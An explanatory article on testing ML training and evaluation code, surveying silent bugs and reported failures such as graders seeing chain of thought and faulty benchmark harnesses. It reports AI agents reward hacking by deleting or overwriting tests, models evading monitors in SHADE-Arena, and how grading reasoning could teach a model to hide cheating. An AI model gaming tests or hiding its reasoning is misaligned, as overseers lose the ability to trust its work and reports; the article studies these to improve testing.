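Peer review rarely makes up for missing tests. Reiter (2024), in *Common flaws in NLP evaluation experiments*, points out that reviewers of language-processing papers usually can't see the code. *Unresponsive authors and experimental flaws* (Reiter, 2023) describes an attempt to replicate six published experiments in that field. All six had flaws, including bugs in the code, randomisation errors and reported results that didn't match the data.

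### Mistakes in PyTorch programs

In *Investigating and Detecting Silent Bugs in PyTorch Programs*, Hong, Sun and colleagues began with 14,523 posts from the PyTorch forum. They used a chatbot to discard irrelevant posts, then read the rest themselves and found 365 silent bugs.

| Cause | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong loss or activation function | 62 | Applying softmax before a loss that already includes it |
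| Faulty data or data handling | 59 | Forgetting to shuffle the dataset |
| Missing or misplaced training step | 56 | Not clearing the old gradients before computing new ones |
| Broken path for the gradient | 47 | Copying the loss into a new variable with no link to the model |
| Unsuitable settings | 40 | A learning rate that is too high |
| Faulty evaluation | 27 | Leaving the model in training mode |
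| Wrong initial weights | 27 | Moving a model from Keras without changing PyTorch's defaults |
| Other | 47 | Using the GPU inefficiently |

The example in the first row is easy to overlook because the model still learns. PyTorch's cross-entropy loss applies a softmax itself, so a programmer who adds another applies it twice. With ten classes, the best possible output of the first softmax is 1 for the right class and 0 for the other nine. The second softmax turns that 1 into e/(e + 9) ≈ 0.232, so the loss is −ln 0.232 ≈ 1.46. Training can lower the loss from about 2.30, its value for an untrained model, but never below 1.46. A test that trains on one batch and requires a loss close to zero would reveal the mistake.

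Loss and activation functions caused more of these bugs than anything else in the table, yet they were among the least tested components in the TensorFlow projects. The two studies cover different frameworks, but together they suggest that developers should test how they use a library's loss function, even if they trust the function itself.

Hong and colleagues also found 14 recurring patterns in the code. Six of them involve a missing operation, which a coverage report wouldn't show. They built a checker that looks for such patterns without running the program. It found 85.3% of the bugs in code that matched the patterns it checks for. About half of the 365 bugs matched no pattern, so its detection rate for the whole collection would be closer to 40%.

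### Bugs inside Keras and TensorFlow

A bug in the framework can make a user's correct code give wrong results. For *Silent Bugs in Deep Learning Frameworks* (2021), Tambon, Nikanjam and colleagues read 1,168 closed bug reports about Keras, the part of TensorFlow that most users program with. They found 77 silent bugs that somebody had reproduced and the developers had fixed.

In one case, a user trained a tiny model on four examples until it reached 100% accuracy, but after the model was saved and loaded again, the reported accuracy was 50%. The reported loss was still zero, which is possible only if the model gives every right answer a probability of practically 1. So the weights were probably fine and the accuracy calculation was wrong, although Tambon and colleagues say that loading had changed the weights. A round-trip test that compared accuracy and loss before saving and after loading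 would have caught the bug, whichever explanation is right.

Neither collection covers compilers, which Li and colleagues studied separately for that reason.

### Ten days of faulty training at BLOOM

In *Training with Confidence*, Jiang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) studied 88 silent errors from across the whole training process, which they collected from GitHub, forums and company reports. User code and frameworks each caused 32% of the errors. Mathematical operations and hardware each caused 12%, compilers caused 8%, and other factors caused the rest.

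One of the errors affected BLOOM, a language model with 176 billion parameters trained on 384 GPUs over three and a half months in 2022. The training code split large layers across GPUs but gave each GPU a full copy of small layers called LayerNorms. The copies should have stayed identical, but a bug in the optimizer limited the size of their gradients on only the first GPU, so they gradually diverged.

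The loss looked normal, and the BLOOM developers noticed the bug after ten days, while investigating a different error. To measure its effect, Jiang and colleagues reproduced the bug in a small model and merged the mismatched copies, as the BLOOM team had to do. The merged model's test loss was 2.7% too high after 2,000 steps and 4.7% too high after 4,000.

### Learning rules from programs that work

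A test that compared the copies after each step would have caught the BLOOM bug almost immediately, but somebody would have had to think of writing it. Jiang and colleagues built a tool, TrainCheck, that works out such rules from programs that are known to run correctly, such as the official examples for a library. It does this in four steps:

1. It runs the example programs and records their function calls and every change to the model and optimizer.
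2. It fills in five general templates to produce possible rules. One template requires two values to be equal, for instance, and another requires certain functions to run in a fixed order.
3. It sorts the recorded cases into those that follow a possible rule and those that break it, and looks for a condition that separates them. If it finds none, it drops the rule.
4. It checks the remaining rules while a new program trains.

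The third step matters because many useful rules hold only in special cases. The rule "weights are the same on every GPU" is false for most layers in a model like BLOOM, because they are split so that each GPU holds a different part. In the recorded data, the rule failed 38 times for each time it held. A tool that kept only rules that usually hold would have discarded it. TrainCheck instead inferred from a run on two GPUs that the rule applies to layers that aren't split.

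TrainCheck detected 18 of 20 real errors, each within one training step of the fault first taking effect. Monitoring the loss, accuracy and size of the gradients detected two of the 20, and tools that check array shapes detected one. TrainCheck identified the exact cause of ten of the errors it detected and came close to the cause of the other eight.

One of those errors was in the code that prepares images and text for the Pixtral model. The code returned only the first example in each batch, so the model trained on a fraction of the data. TrainCheck had inferred from an example for another model that the input and output sizes should match.

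TrainCheck missed two errors. In one, training stopped too early because the code had miscalculated the number of steps. In the other, a function saved a model incorrectly. TrainCheck doesn't track ordinary Python numbers or a function's local variables.

The result depends partly on having suitable examples. With two programs similar to the faulty one, the tool detected 82% of the 18 errors on average, and with five programs chosen at random it detected 76%. Unsuitable examples also cause false alarms. In one case, 48 of the 100 violations the tool reported were irrelevant. Of those, 26 were for not using ReLU, which the model wasn't supposed to use.

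TrainCheck also found six new bugs, but three weren't silent in the usual sense, since one raised an error and two made the program hang. It would probably miss many wrong formulas, such as a masked loss that divides by the wrong number, because the code still calls the expected functions in the expected order and returns a result of the right shape.

### Good results from faulty code

Collections of bugs include only those that someone noticed, and people are less likely to notice a bug when the results are good. *When Good and Reproducible Results are a Giant with Feet of Clay* (Papi, Gaido and colleagues, 2024) reports three bugs in widely used implementations of the Conformer, a leading model design for speech recognition and translation at the time. In experiments on several languages, the faulty code still gave good, reproducible results.

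Rerunning the same code repeats the same mistake, so a reproducible result can still be wrong. If a bug lowers an existing method's accuracy by two points and a new method beats it by one, the new method may be worse. To help prevent such errors, Papi and colleagues published a code quality checklist and pangoliNN, a library of tests for neural networks. In a more recent example of a faulty model in wide circulation, Gwardys found mixed-up images in the image classifier GCViT in 2026.

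### Bugs missing from the collections

The collections can't show how many silent bugs exist, because they contain only bugs that somebody noticed and explained. Hong and colleagues used only forum posts marked as solved, and Tambon and colleagues used only bugs that the developers had fixed. TrainCheck's detection rate of 18 out of 20 likewise applies only to errors with a known cause.

This selection also distorts which kinds of bug look common. Suppose bugs that stop the loss from falling and bugs that lower accuracy by one point are equally common. If users notice half of the first kind but only one in twenty of the second, a collection will contain ten times as many of the first. About 80% of the PyTorch bugs caused visibly abnormal outputs, and the share among all silent bugs is probably lower. Bugs that improve a score may be especially rare in collections, since people tend to look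 for mistakes when a result disappoints them.

Code inside AI companies may also have different bugs. Of the 88 training errors, 86 came from GitHub or public forums. An experienced team might make fewer basic mistakes, such as forgetting to clear the gradients, although Hong and colleagues found that people with more than a year of experience still asked about simple bugs.

Very large training runs have problems that are rare in small projects. *SDCs in the Wild* (2026) describes 40 incidents at ByteDance in which defective GPUs silently corrupted calculations. These GPUs often passed general stress tests and failed only on particular training data, so the company's diagnostic tool reruns the exact work that went wrong. Testing the code on a healthy GPU would not have revealed these faults.

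Large companies don't always notice problems quickly either. Jiang and colleagues report that when Bloomberg trained its language model BloombergGPT, the loss stopped improving for seven days before the developers noticed. A failed run of that size is expensive, so companies have a strong reason to test more than most public projects do, but outsiders can rarely see their tests or bug reports.

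## Failures reported from safety-relevant training

AI companies seldom publish bug reports, but some describe their training mistakes in safety documents. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both disclosed that graders had received text the companies meant to withhold. Other cases come from open-source libraries, where anyone can read the faulty code.

### Graders that saw the chain of thought

Many developers want a grader to judge a model's answer without seeing its chain of thought, so that training doesn't teach the model to write reasoning that merely looks good. In December 2025, Anthropic added a paragraph to the system card (the document that describes a model's testing) for Claude Opus 4.5 to clarify that it was still not training on the model's chain of thought (Anthropic, 2025).

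In April 2026, Anthropic reported that a technical error had broken this rule for a newer model, Claude Mythos Preview. In about 8% of the model's reinforcement learning episodes (single attempts at a task), the reward code had access to the chain of thought. The affected episodes involved operating a computer through its screen, office work, or a small set of science and mathematics problems. In some cases the reward code included a preference model, which scores how good a response seems. The same error affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, but Anthropic gave the 8% figure only for Mythos Preview.

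Anthropic already had two safeguards. Before training, it checked its environments for rewards that a model could earn by cheating and rewards that didn't match the instructions. The check found numerous problems, but Anthropic says it didn't catch every faulty environment in time. During training, Anthropic used a monitor to detect bad behaviour by the model. It tested a key part of the monitor on known examples of cheating, much as mutation testing plants known faults, and that part reliably detected about 90% of them. But such a monitor would probably not detect a grader receiving too much text, since the model may be behaving well.

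*Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, from the AI safety research organisation Redwood Research, counts this as at least the second independent error of its kind at Anthropic. (CoT stands for chain of thought.) An earlier error exposed the chain of thought in less than 0.01% of Opus 4.6's training samples, mostly near the end of training. Graders had also seen the reasoning of an older model, Opus 4, apparently because Anthropic hadn't decided how much it wanted to avoid this. No test could have reported the Opus 4 case as a bug, because there was no clear rule for the code to break.

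### What a monitor can lose

A chain of thought can reveal cheating that is hard to see in the final result. OpenAI gave a coding agent partly finished programs and told it to make all the unit tests pass. A second model monitored the agent's reasoning, actions and outputs, and was very good at flagging attempts to subvert the tests. During training, the agent found two ways to cheat that worked in nearly all of its environments.

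Suppose an agent writes "I'll delete the tests that fail" in its reasoning and then does so. A grader that sees only the test results might give it full marks, while one that also reads the reasoning might give it zero. The agent can avoid the zero either by fixing the program or by deleting the tests without writing about it. If training teaches it to do the latter, the cheating continues and the grader loses its best evidence of it.

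Anthropic doesn't know whether the error changed Mythos Preview's reasoning, and the available measurements are inconclusive. In SHADE-Arena, a model tries to complete a secret side task without a monitor noticing. Among transcripts with long chains of thought, Mythos Preview succeeded in about 3.8%, compared with roughly none for earlier models. The exposed reasoning could have contributed, but Mythos Preview is also more capable overall, and Opus 4.6 had trained with the same error. In a separate experiment, Anthropic replaced the model's reasoning on mathematics problems with a paraphrase, and the model solved them just as well, so it doesn't seem to hide useful information in its choice of words, at least in mathematics.

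Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood suspects that other parts of Anthropic's training matter more than these accidents. Claude models sometimes reason in the answer itself, where graders can read it. Training that makes answers look better could therefore also change how the models reason in private. New models also learn partly from transcripts of older ones, so they might inherit a habit of leaving things out.

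### OpenAI's evidence that little harm was done

OpenAI found a similar problem when it built a system to automatically detect graders with access to chains of thought and ran it on past training runs. The affected models included GPT-5.4 Thinking and GPT-5.4 Instant. After investigating, OpenAI concluded that the exposure probably hadn't made the models' reasoning much less useful for monitoring.

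Redwood staff saw a draft of that investigation, and OpenAI added answers to their most important questions. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* describes OpenAI's main evidence:

- Seeing the chain of thought had no easily measurable effect on the graders' scores. Graders with and without access agreed about as often as two graders without access that had slightly different prompts.
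- A score for how well the chain of thought supports monitoring stayed fairly constant during the affected stages of training. OpenAI also retrained GPT-5.4 Instant, and the score didn't change. It did not retrain GPT-5.4 Thinking.
- OpenAI ran experiments that deliberately rewarded certain properties of the reasoning, such as sounding confident. All but one used more affected samples than any of the released models had, and the amounts of training it tried were not enough to change those properties.

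Redwood mostly agreed with OpenAI. Its reviewer wrote that the evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern he would otherwise have had about releasing the models.

These measurements can still miss small effects, just as a differential test with a loose tolerance can. Two graders with different prompts might disagree 3% of the time. If so, the comparison can't rule out that the chain of thought changed 1% of the scores. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected graders scored 1.5% of the training episodes. If the whole run covered ten trillion tokens, as the reviewer guesses, 1% of that 1.5% would still be 1.5 billion tokens.

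The reviewer also described a more specific way for harm to go unnoticed. If the model mentioned a wish for power in 0.1% of the affected episodes, and the grader lowered the reward only in those, the model could learn to stop mentioning it. The rest of its reasoning would not change, so the monitoring score would stay the same. He put the chance that training had suppressed something of this kind at about 3%.

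In that example, the grader would penalise 1.5% × 0.1% = 0.0015% of episodes, or about one in 67,000. The review gives 0.015%, which is ten times too high. The correction makes the scenario somewhat less likely, but the full training run was so large that it remains possible.

Even then, the chain of thought would probably still reveal an actual attempt to do damage, since the model would have to plan it. Early evidence that the model had bad goals is more likely to be lost. The reviewer added that the published evidence wouldn't convince someone who suspected OpenAI of reporting selectively, because OpenAI backed several of its claims with evidence it didn't share.

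### Changing only the chain of thought

Redwood proposed testing for this fault directly by taking random training episodes, changing only the chain of thought in each one, and recomputing the reward. The reward should stay the same, which is a metamorphic relation.

```
def test_reward_ignores_reasoning(episodes):
    for ep in episodes:
        before = reward(ep)
        for text in ["", "I know this answer is wrong.", "I deleted the tests."]:
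            changed = replace(ep, chain_of_thought=text)
            assert reward(changed) == before
```

The test result depends on the replacement text. If a preference model lowers the reward only when the reasoning admits to cheating, a harmless paraphrase won't change the score, and the test will pass. The examples above therefore include two admissions of cheating.

The exact comparison in the last line works for graders that always return the same score for the same input, but a language model grader may not. Redwood points out that a tester could still detect changes larger than the normal variation. Suppose scores range from 0 to 10, with random variation that has a standard deviation of 1. If the new reasoning shifts the average score by one point, about 16 episodes give an 80% chance of detecting the shift at the usual 5% significance level. In one of the Redwood reviewer's scenarios,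 the chain of thought changes the score by one point only 1% of the time. If those changes all go in the same direction, the average shift is 0.01 points, and the test needs about 157,000 episodes.

The grader's input is easier to test than its score. A tester can put a random string such as "k7Qz91" in the chain of thought and search for it in everything the reward code receives. If the string turns up, the code has exposed the reasoning, whether or not the score changed. This test wouldn't detect a leak through a summary, because the summary would probably leave out the string.

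The other methods are much worse at catching this fault. The code that passes text to the grader runs in every episode, so a coverage report would show it as fully tested. A gradient check would miss the fault too, because policy-gradient training treats the reward as a fixed number and doesn't differentiate it. A differential test works if the reference grader receives only the answer, which is close to what OpenAI did in its investigation. But if both graders get their input from the same faulty function, they will agree and the test will pass.

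Whether a reward should ignore the model's reasoning also depends on what the developers want. According to Hugging Face's *Paper Index*, a guide to the methods that the TRL library supports, DeepSeek-R1's training included a reward for not mixing languages. The developers deliberately applied that reward to the reasoning, so correct code would fail a test that requires rewards to ignore the reasoning.

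### How many episodes to inspect

Reading what the grader received is an even simpler check. Redwood thinks an audit of 100 random samples would probably have caught the 8% fault. If a share p of episodes are faulty, the probability of finding at least one faulty episode in n random samples is 1 − (1 − p)^n. The same reasoning bounds a failure rate after n passing tests.

| Fault | Share of episodes | Chance of finding it in 100 samples | Samples needed for a 95% chance |
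|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 8% | 99.98% | 36 |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 1.5% | 78% | 199 |
| Earlier Opus 4.6 error | 0.01% at most | 1% at most | about 30,000 or more |

These figures hold only if the person reading the samples would recognise the fault. A reviewer who didn't know that the company wanted to keep reasoning away from graders might see a chain of thought in the input and not realise it was a fault.

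Reading 30,000 episodes by hand is impractical, but there are ways to find a rare fault by reading fewer. Redwood suggests concentrating some of the audit on especially influential parts of training, such as the end. If all the faulty samples in the last row of the table fell within the final 1% of training, up to 1% of the samples there would be faulty, and reading about 300 of them would be enough. A team could also inspect one episode from each environment. The Mythos Preview error occurred in particular environments, so it may well have affected every episode in them.

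Redwood estimated that noticing the error in Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 should have taken a few hours, and that a fairly reliable process for catching faulty environments before training would take a couple of person-weeks to build. It guessed that many groups at Anthropic were writing environments in parallel and that nobody was responsible for checking all of them for this kind of error. That would also explain why the company made similar mistakes repeatedly after deciding to avoid them.

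### The reversed reward of 2019

An older failure at OpenAI had a much more obvious effect. Ziegler and colleagues described it in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), an early experiment in training language models on human ratings. The training objective combined a reward r, learned from the ratings, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model:

R = r − β log(π(y)/π_ref(y))

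The second term is a KL penalty, and β sets its strength.

A code refactor accidentally reversed the signs of both the reward and the penalty. Reversing the reward alone would usually produce gibberish, but with both reversed, the penalty apparently still kept the text fluent while training pushed the model toward the lowest possible ratings. Raters had been told to give very low ratings to sexually explicit text, so the model learned to write it. The researchers were asleep during the run and noticed only after it had finished.

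The effect on the objective is easy to reproduce with β = 0.1. In the table, "drift" means the logarithm in the formula.

| Text | Correct objective | Faulty objective |
|---|---|---|
| Reward 2, drift 0.5 | 1.95 | −2.05 |
| Reward rises to 3 | 2.95 | −3.05 |
| Drift rises to 1.5 | 1.85 | −2.15 |

A property-based test that checks whether more drift lowers the objective passes on both the correct and the faulty code. One that checks whether a higher reward raises the objective takes only a few lines and fails on the faulty code. A differential test against the old code, which was available as a reference, would have been just as effective, because reorganising code shouldn't change its results. Coverage and gradient checks would have missed the bug, as they would any reversed sign in a loss.

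### An importance ratio in TRL

Not every wrong objective produces such shocking text. Bajaj (2026), in *Evaluation Blindness*, describes a bug in TRL's implementation of GRPO that affected how training penalises drift. The code corrects for changes in the model since it wrote the text, using an importance ratio for each token:

w = (probability under the current model) / (probability under the model that wrote the text)

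TRL can also combine the ratios for each token into a single ratio for the whole text. According to Hugging Face's guide, the single ratio is their geometric mean, so ratios of 2 and 0.5 combine to √(2 × 0.5) = 1. Users can choose to weight the reward by this single ratio. The bug was that the code also used it to correct the penalty, when it should have used each token's own ratio.

Suppose the two tokens have penalties of 0.3 and 0.1. With separate ratios, the corrected total is 2 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.65. With the single ratio, it is 1 × 0.3 + 1 × 0.1 = 0.4, so the penalty is almost 40% too small. For other texts it can be too large.

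Bajaj reports that the loss still fell normally and that a contributor found the bug by comparing the code with DeepSeek's published specification. Some details of the account are imprecise. Bajaj puts the original reference model in the denominator of the ratio, whereas TRL's guide puts the model that generated the text there. Bajaj also treats the combined ratio as an ordinary average, which would be 1.25 in this example.

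Its claim that the bug affected any GRPO run with the single-ratio option turned on is probably too broad, because the bug could matter only if the run also used a drift penalty with this correction. GSPO, the method that introduced the single ratio, set the penalty to zero, so anyone who copied its published settings would have avoided the problem.

There is some preliminary evidence that a mistake in the drift penalty could affect safety as well as the benchmark score. Golechha, Black and Bloom, of the UK's AI Security Institute, compared two training runs in which models learned to cheat on coding tasks. The model trained with a drift penalty gave reasoning that didn't match what it did, while the model trained without one gave faithful reasoning. The comparison covers only two runs, so it is weak evidence about drift penalties in general.

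A property-based test could catch the TRL bug by changing the probability of one token and checking that the correction for the other tokens stays the same. The test would need two different models, because if the current model is the same as the one that generated the text, every ratio is 1 and the buggy and fixed code return the same loss.

### When the reference had the same bug

Liger-Kernel, the second library involved, shows how a differential test can go wrong. It provides faster versions of common training calculations, including TRL's GRPO loss. Its code originally used a separate ratio for each token in the penalty, even when the user had chosen a single ratio. In April 2026, a contributor proposed changing this to match TRL, describing the difference as a bug in Liger-Kernel.

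The library already had a test that compared its fast code with a slower reference. The test passed because, in the contributor's words, the reference "had the identical bug". The proposal therefore changed both the fast code and the reference, and extended the test to cover the single-ratio option.

But if Bajaj's account is right, the bug was in TRL, and Liger-Kernel's original formula was correct. The proposal would have replaced a correct formula with a faulty one in both the code and its reference, so the new tests would have passed. The two libraries would then have agreed, and the error could have been found only by checking them against the specification.

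Comparing the libraries helped in another case. TRL often generates text with vLLM, a fast engine for running language models. The engine and the training code can give noticeably different probabilities even with the same weights, so TRL multiplies each token's loss by another ratio to correct for the difference. Liger-Kernel (2026) could not receive this ratio and left the correction out. Its gradients were about 100 times larger than those from TRL's own code, and a contributor added the correction in February.

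Comparing gradients would catch an error of that size at almost any tolerance. The learning curve might not reveal it, because gradient clipping and Adam could hide much of the difference. A coverage report wouldn't show the omission.

### Averaging over unequal batches

The same proposal to Liger-Kernel fixed a mistake in gradient accumulation. When a batch is too large for a GPU's memory, the program splits it into micro-batches, adds up their gradients and takes one optimizer step. The result should be the same as if the whole batch had fit in memory.

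Suppose one micro-batch contains 10 tokens with a loss of 2 each, and another contains 90 tokens with a loss of 1 each. The correct average is (20 + 90)/100 = 1.1. If the program averages each micro-batch separately and then averages the two results, it gets (2 + 1)/2 = 1.5, because each token in the short micro-batch counts nine times as much as a token in the long one.

For three of its loss types, Liger-Kernel incorrectly divided the loss by the number of tokens in the current micro-batch, whereas TRL divides by the total across all the micro-batches. In safety training, this could give short refusals more influence than long, helpful answers if they fell in different micro-batches.

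The two methods agree if every micro-batch has the same number of tokens, so a test on texts of equal length passes. A metamorphic test works better. It checks that splitting a batch in different ways leaves the gradient unchanged apart from rounding, and it needs no second implementation. A tester could run eight texts of very different lengths as one batch, then as four micro-batches of two, and compare the gradients. Checking the gradient numerically on a single micro-batch wouldn't reveal the error, because the gradient of each micro-batch's own average is correct.

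The contributor added a test that doubles the total token count passed to the function and checks that the loss and gradients halve. This is a sensible check that the function uses the count, but it can't confirm that the training program passes in the right count, and the next mistake could easily occur there.

Someone who checked TRL's behaviour in its documentation might have been misled. For one recipe that uses the same loss type, Hugging Face's guide says the average is taken over the tokens in the current batch "but not over the accumulated batch". The Liger-Kernel contributor, working from TRL's code, described the opposite. Either the guide or the contributor's description is presumably out of date or mistaken, so a test based on the guide could have failed correct code.

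### Models that never learn to stop

A model also has to learn when to end its answer, so each training text ends with a special end-of-text token. The loss mask has to include that token, but the mask for GLM-5.3-Flash left it out.

Programmers commonly make this mistake when a model has no padding token and they reuse the end-of-text token for padding. The code then excludes every copy of that token from the loss, including the one that marks the actual end of the text.

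| Token | The | answer | is | 7 | end | end | end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | text | text | text | text | real ending | padding | padding |
| Correct mask | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Faulty mask | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The faulty version passes several reasonable tests. Adding more padding doesn't change its loss, every padding token has a mask of 0, and the loss falls during training because the model is learning everything except when to stop. A single test is also enough to give the code full coverage.

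A tester can catch the bug by checking that the mask selects exactly one end-of-text token in each complete reply. The check should exempt texts that the program has cut short, since they have no real ending. Printing the mask for one short example, as in the table, would also reveal the bug to anyone who knows what to look for.

### A dataset that was never loaded

Training can go wrong because data is missing, even when all of the code is correct. According to 2025 reports about Claude Opus 4, Anthropic accidentally left a fine-tuning dataset out of the training of early versions. Those versions were too willing to follow harmful instructions in the system prompt, the text a developer uses to set up a model. Anthropic reportedly found the problem by testing the model's behaviour, and restoring the data largely fixed it.

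Line coverage can't detect that a dataset was left out of training. The program may load datasets from a list in a configuration file, and the same lines run whether the list has 19 entries or 20. A property-based test of the data loader passes because the loader correctly handles every dataset it receives. A gradient check also passes because the gradients are correct for the data that was loaded. The loss doesn't reveal the omission either, since nobody knows exactly what it should have been with the missing data.

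A differential test can catch the omission if the reference is a separate list of what the training should include. After loading the data, the program counts the examples from each source and compares the counts with the list. If the list includes 5,000 examples of harmful system prompts and the program has loaded none, it stops before training. The list must not come from the configuration file, or the same dataset could be missing from both.

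## Failures reported from evaluation pipelines

A correct evaluation may show that something is wrong when a bug in training code changes the model, but a bug in evaluation code changes only the score, and there is usually no later check to expose the error. *Towards Evaluation Engineering*, a 2026 study of evaluation harnesses, treats this as a form of the oracle problem, in which people take the harness's own output as the truth because they have no independent reference.

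In *Position* (2026), researchers describe an extreme failure in a 3,700-line harness they built. Its Python client and its server interpreted the same data differently, so the harness silently recorded every script failure as a success. Most wrong scores look more plausible than that, like those in the faulty Gymnasium log.

### Six faults in HealthCraft

*HealthCraft* (Dent, 2026) describes a simulated emergency department for testing language models. A model works through 195 tasks using 24 tools, which search patient records, order treatments and arrange transfers. The grader checks 2,255 yes-or-no criteria, 515 of them safety-critical. Failing any safety-critical criterion sets the reward for the attempt to zero. Otherwise, the reward is the share of criteria the model met.

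Dent circulated results from version 7 before learning of six faults in the harness. For each fault, the table lists a check that could have found it.

| Fault | Possible check | Kind of check |
|---|---|---|
| The grader ignored some qualifiers in tool calls | Change only the qualifier and see whether the verdict changes | Metamorphic relation |
| The model's description of the tools didn't match the server's rules | Generate calls that fit the description and see whether the server accepts them | Property-based test |
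| Some patient records lacked links that the criteria required | Run a correct solution | Known-good answer |
| Some prompts included the policy text twice, which pushed out clinical information | Read the full prompt | Transcript reading |
| The harness silently loaded 5 medical conditions if it couldn't find the full set | Compare the number loaded with the expected 370 | Comparison with a separate count |
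| A transfer counted as complete before the log showed the receiving hospital's response | Check the order of events in every transfer | Property-based test |

A coverage report might have shown that no test ran the code for loading five conditions, but it would probably have missed the other faults. Gradient checks don't apply, because the harness computes no derivatives.

The scores changed a lot between versions 7 and 8, mainly for one model.

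| Measure | Claude Opus 4.6, version 7 | Claude Opus 4.6, version 8 | GPT-5.4, version 7 | GPT-5.4, version 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average reward | 0.730 | 0.634 | 0.264 | 0.546 |
| Attempts that met every criterion | 26.8% | 24.8% | 4.6% | 12.6% |

Claude leads in both versions, though Dent describes the result as a re-ordering of the models. Claude's lead in average reward fell from 0.47 to 0.09. Its two-point drop in the second row could be chance, since the 95% confidence interval for its new score runs from 21.5% to 28.4%, but GPT-5.4's rise is too large to be chance.

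Dent attributes GPT-5.4's low scores mainly to three faults in the tools. GPT-5.4 used parameter names exactly as the description gave them, while Claude read the error messages and adapted. For example, if the description calls a parameter `hospital_id` but the server expects `facility_id`, a model that follows the description fails, while one that experiments may succeed. The faulty harness therefore partly measured how well each model copes with wrong documentation, which is a useful skill but not what the benchmark is supposed to test.

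Dent doesn't attribute the change to any single fault, because the fixes went in together. Turning the faults on and off separately seemed more likely to create new errors than to isolate each one's effect.

Regrading the old transcripts with the new grader isolates part of the effect, since the tools and prompts stay the same. Regrading changed 611 verdicts, 602 of them from "met" to "not met". That pattern is hard to reconcile with Dent's statement that the qualifier fault made some criteria impossible to meet. A grader that ignores qualifiers would more often be too lenient, for example by accepting any CT scan when the criterion requires one with contrast.

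Version 8 also has grading problems. A language model judges many of the criteria, so Dent wrote fixed rules for 44 of them and ran a differential test, comparing the two graders on 264 verdicts. They disagreed on 63. In 46 of those, the judge had passed a criterion even though the log contained no successful tool call of the required kind. The fixed rules needed correcting too, because an early version of them counted an order as attempted even if the model had left out a required field.

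### Correct answers marked wrong

CORE-Bench tests whether an AI agent can reproduce a published paper's results from its code and data. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* reports that Claude Opus 4.5's score rose from 42% to 95% after fixes to the benchmark and a change of scaffold (the code that gives a model its instructions and tools). One grader had rejected "96.12" because it expected "96.124991…".

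CORE-Bench's maintainers report in *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* that the new scaffold raised the score from 42% to 78%, and corrections to the grading raised it to 95%. Grading errors therefore account for less than a third of the total rise.

The maintainers had run each paper's code three times and accepted any answer inside a 95% prediction interval. For three runs with mean m and standard deviation s, the usual formula is

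m ± 4.30 × s × √(1 + 1/3) ≈ m ± 5s

If the runs give 96.0, 96.1 and 96.2, their standard deviation is 0.1 and the grader accepts anything from about 95.6 to 96.6. But if the code gives the same number every time, the standard deviation is zero, and the grader counts even a tiny rounding difference as an error.

This is a specification error, because a harness that implemented the formula perfectly would still reject correct answers. A property-based test could catch it by rounding each correct answer slightly and requiring the grader to accept the result. Testing with a known-good answer would catch it only if somebody wrote the answer the way an agent might, because the number copied straight from the original run would pass.

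Strict intervals and unclear instructions affected eight tasks, and the maintainers removed a ninth because its dataset was no longer online. They hadn't noticed these problems earlier because the best agents scored only about 20% when the benchmark was built, so few got far enough to have a correct answer rejected. The maintainers corrected Opus 4.5's score by grading its answers by hand. Other models' automatic scores may also be too low, so comparing them with the corrected 95% would be unfair.

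Anthropic describes a similar problem at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. The instructions for some tasks set a score to reach, but the grader required a higher one. Models that followed the instructions could fail, while those that ignored the target did better. Testing the grader on a known-good answer that scored exactly the target would have exposed the mismatch.

Faults can also occur after grading. METR estimates each model's time horizon, the length of task (in human working time) that it completes half the time. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that correcting a mistake in the statistical model lowered recent models' estimates by up to 20% and affected older models less. One way to test such code is to simulate results for a model with a chosen time horizon and check that the analysis recovers it.

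### Points for doing nothing

In the airline part of τ-bench, an agent helps a simulated customer, and the grader mainly checks whether the airline's database ends in the right state. In 38% of the tasks, the customer asks for something impossible, such as changing a non-refundable ticket, so the agent should refuse and leave the database unchanged.

Zhu, Jin and colleagues point out in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) that an agent that returns nothing also leaves the database unchanged. It scores 38%, while an agent running GPT-4o scores 35%. This too is a specification error, since the harness compares the databases correctly. Running the harness on an empty answer would have revealed the error, which complete coverage would have missed.

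The same team found other ways to score without solving the tasks. SWE-Lancer kept its tests in a password-protected ZIP file, but an agent could overwrite them without the password. Replacing the tests with ones that always pass gave a score of 100%. CVE-Bench, which tests whether agents can attack websites, looked for a SLEEP command in the database log without checking that the database had executed it. This inflated scores by 32.5 percentage points. In both cases, a tester could have found the problem by submitting a fake solution.

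Benchmark answers can also leak to the agents being tested. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) ran agents 21,730 times on nine benchmarks and used a language model to search some of the transcripts. On AssistantBench, they found eight cases where agents had got the answers online. They also found that an agent from τ-bench's official repository had real benchmark tasks among the examples in its prompt, so they discarded its results. A simple property-based test checking that no example in the prompt appears in the benchmark would have caught this overlap before they paid for the runs.

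A year later, *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards* (Liu, 2026) reported a fault that lowered scores on the same leaderboard. τ-bench grades a conversation only if it formally ends. The leaderboard's general-purpose agent often sent a closing message and stopped without triggering that ending, so the harness graded only 51% of its conversations and recorded the rest as failures. The harness graded 98% of the conversations from an agent designed for the benchmark.

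Liu graded the missing conversations, using only the 41 tasks whose solutions read or change the database. The general agent's score rose from 30% to 43%, which closed a 13-point gap between the two agents. Most of the improvement came from tasks that only require reading the database, where an unchanged database again counts as success. On the tasks that require a change, which provide better evidence, the score rose from 28% to 33%, and all 23 newly passing conversations contained the required change.

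Reporting the share of conversations that were graded would have revealed this problem immediately. So would requiring the harness to record an error, rather than a default zero, when a conversation has no grade.

### Unit tests as graders

Coding benchmarks often use a project's unit tests to grade a model's work. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 problems from open-source Python projects. For each problem, the model reads a description and changes the code, and the harness then runs tests the model hasn't seen.

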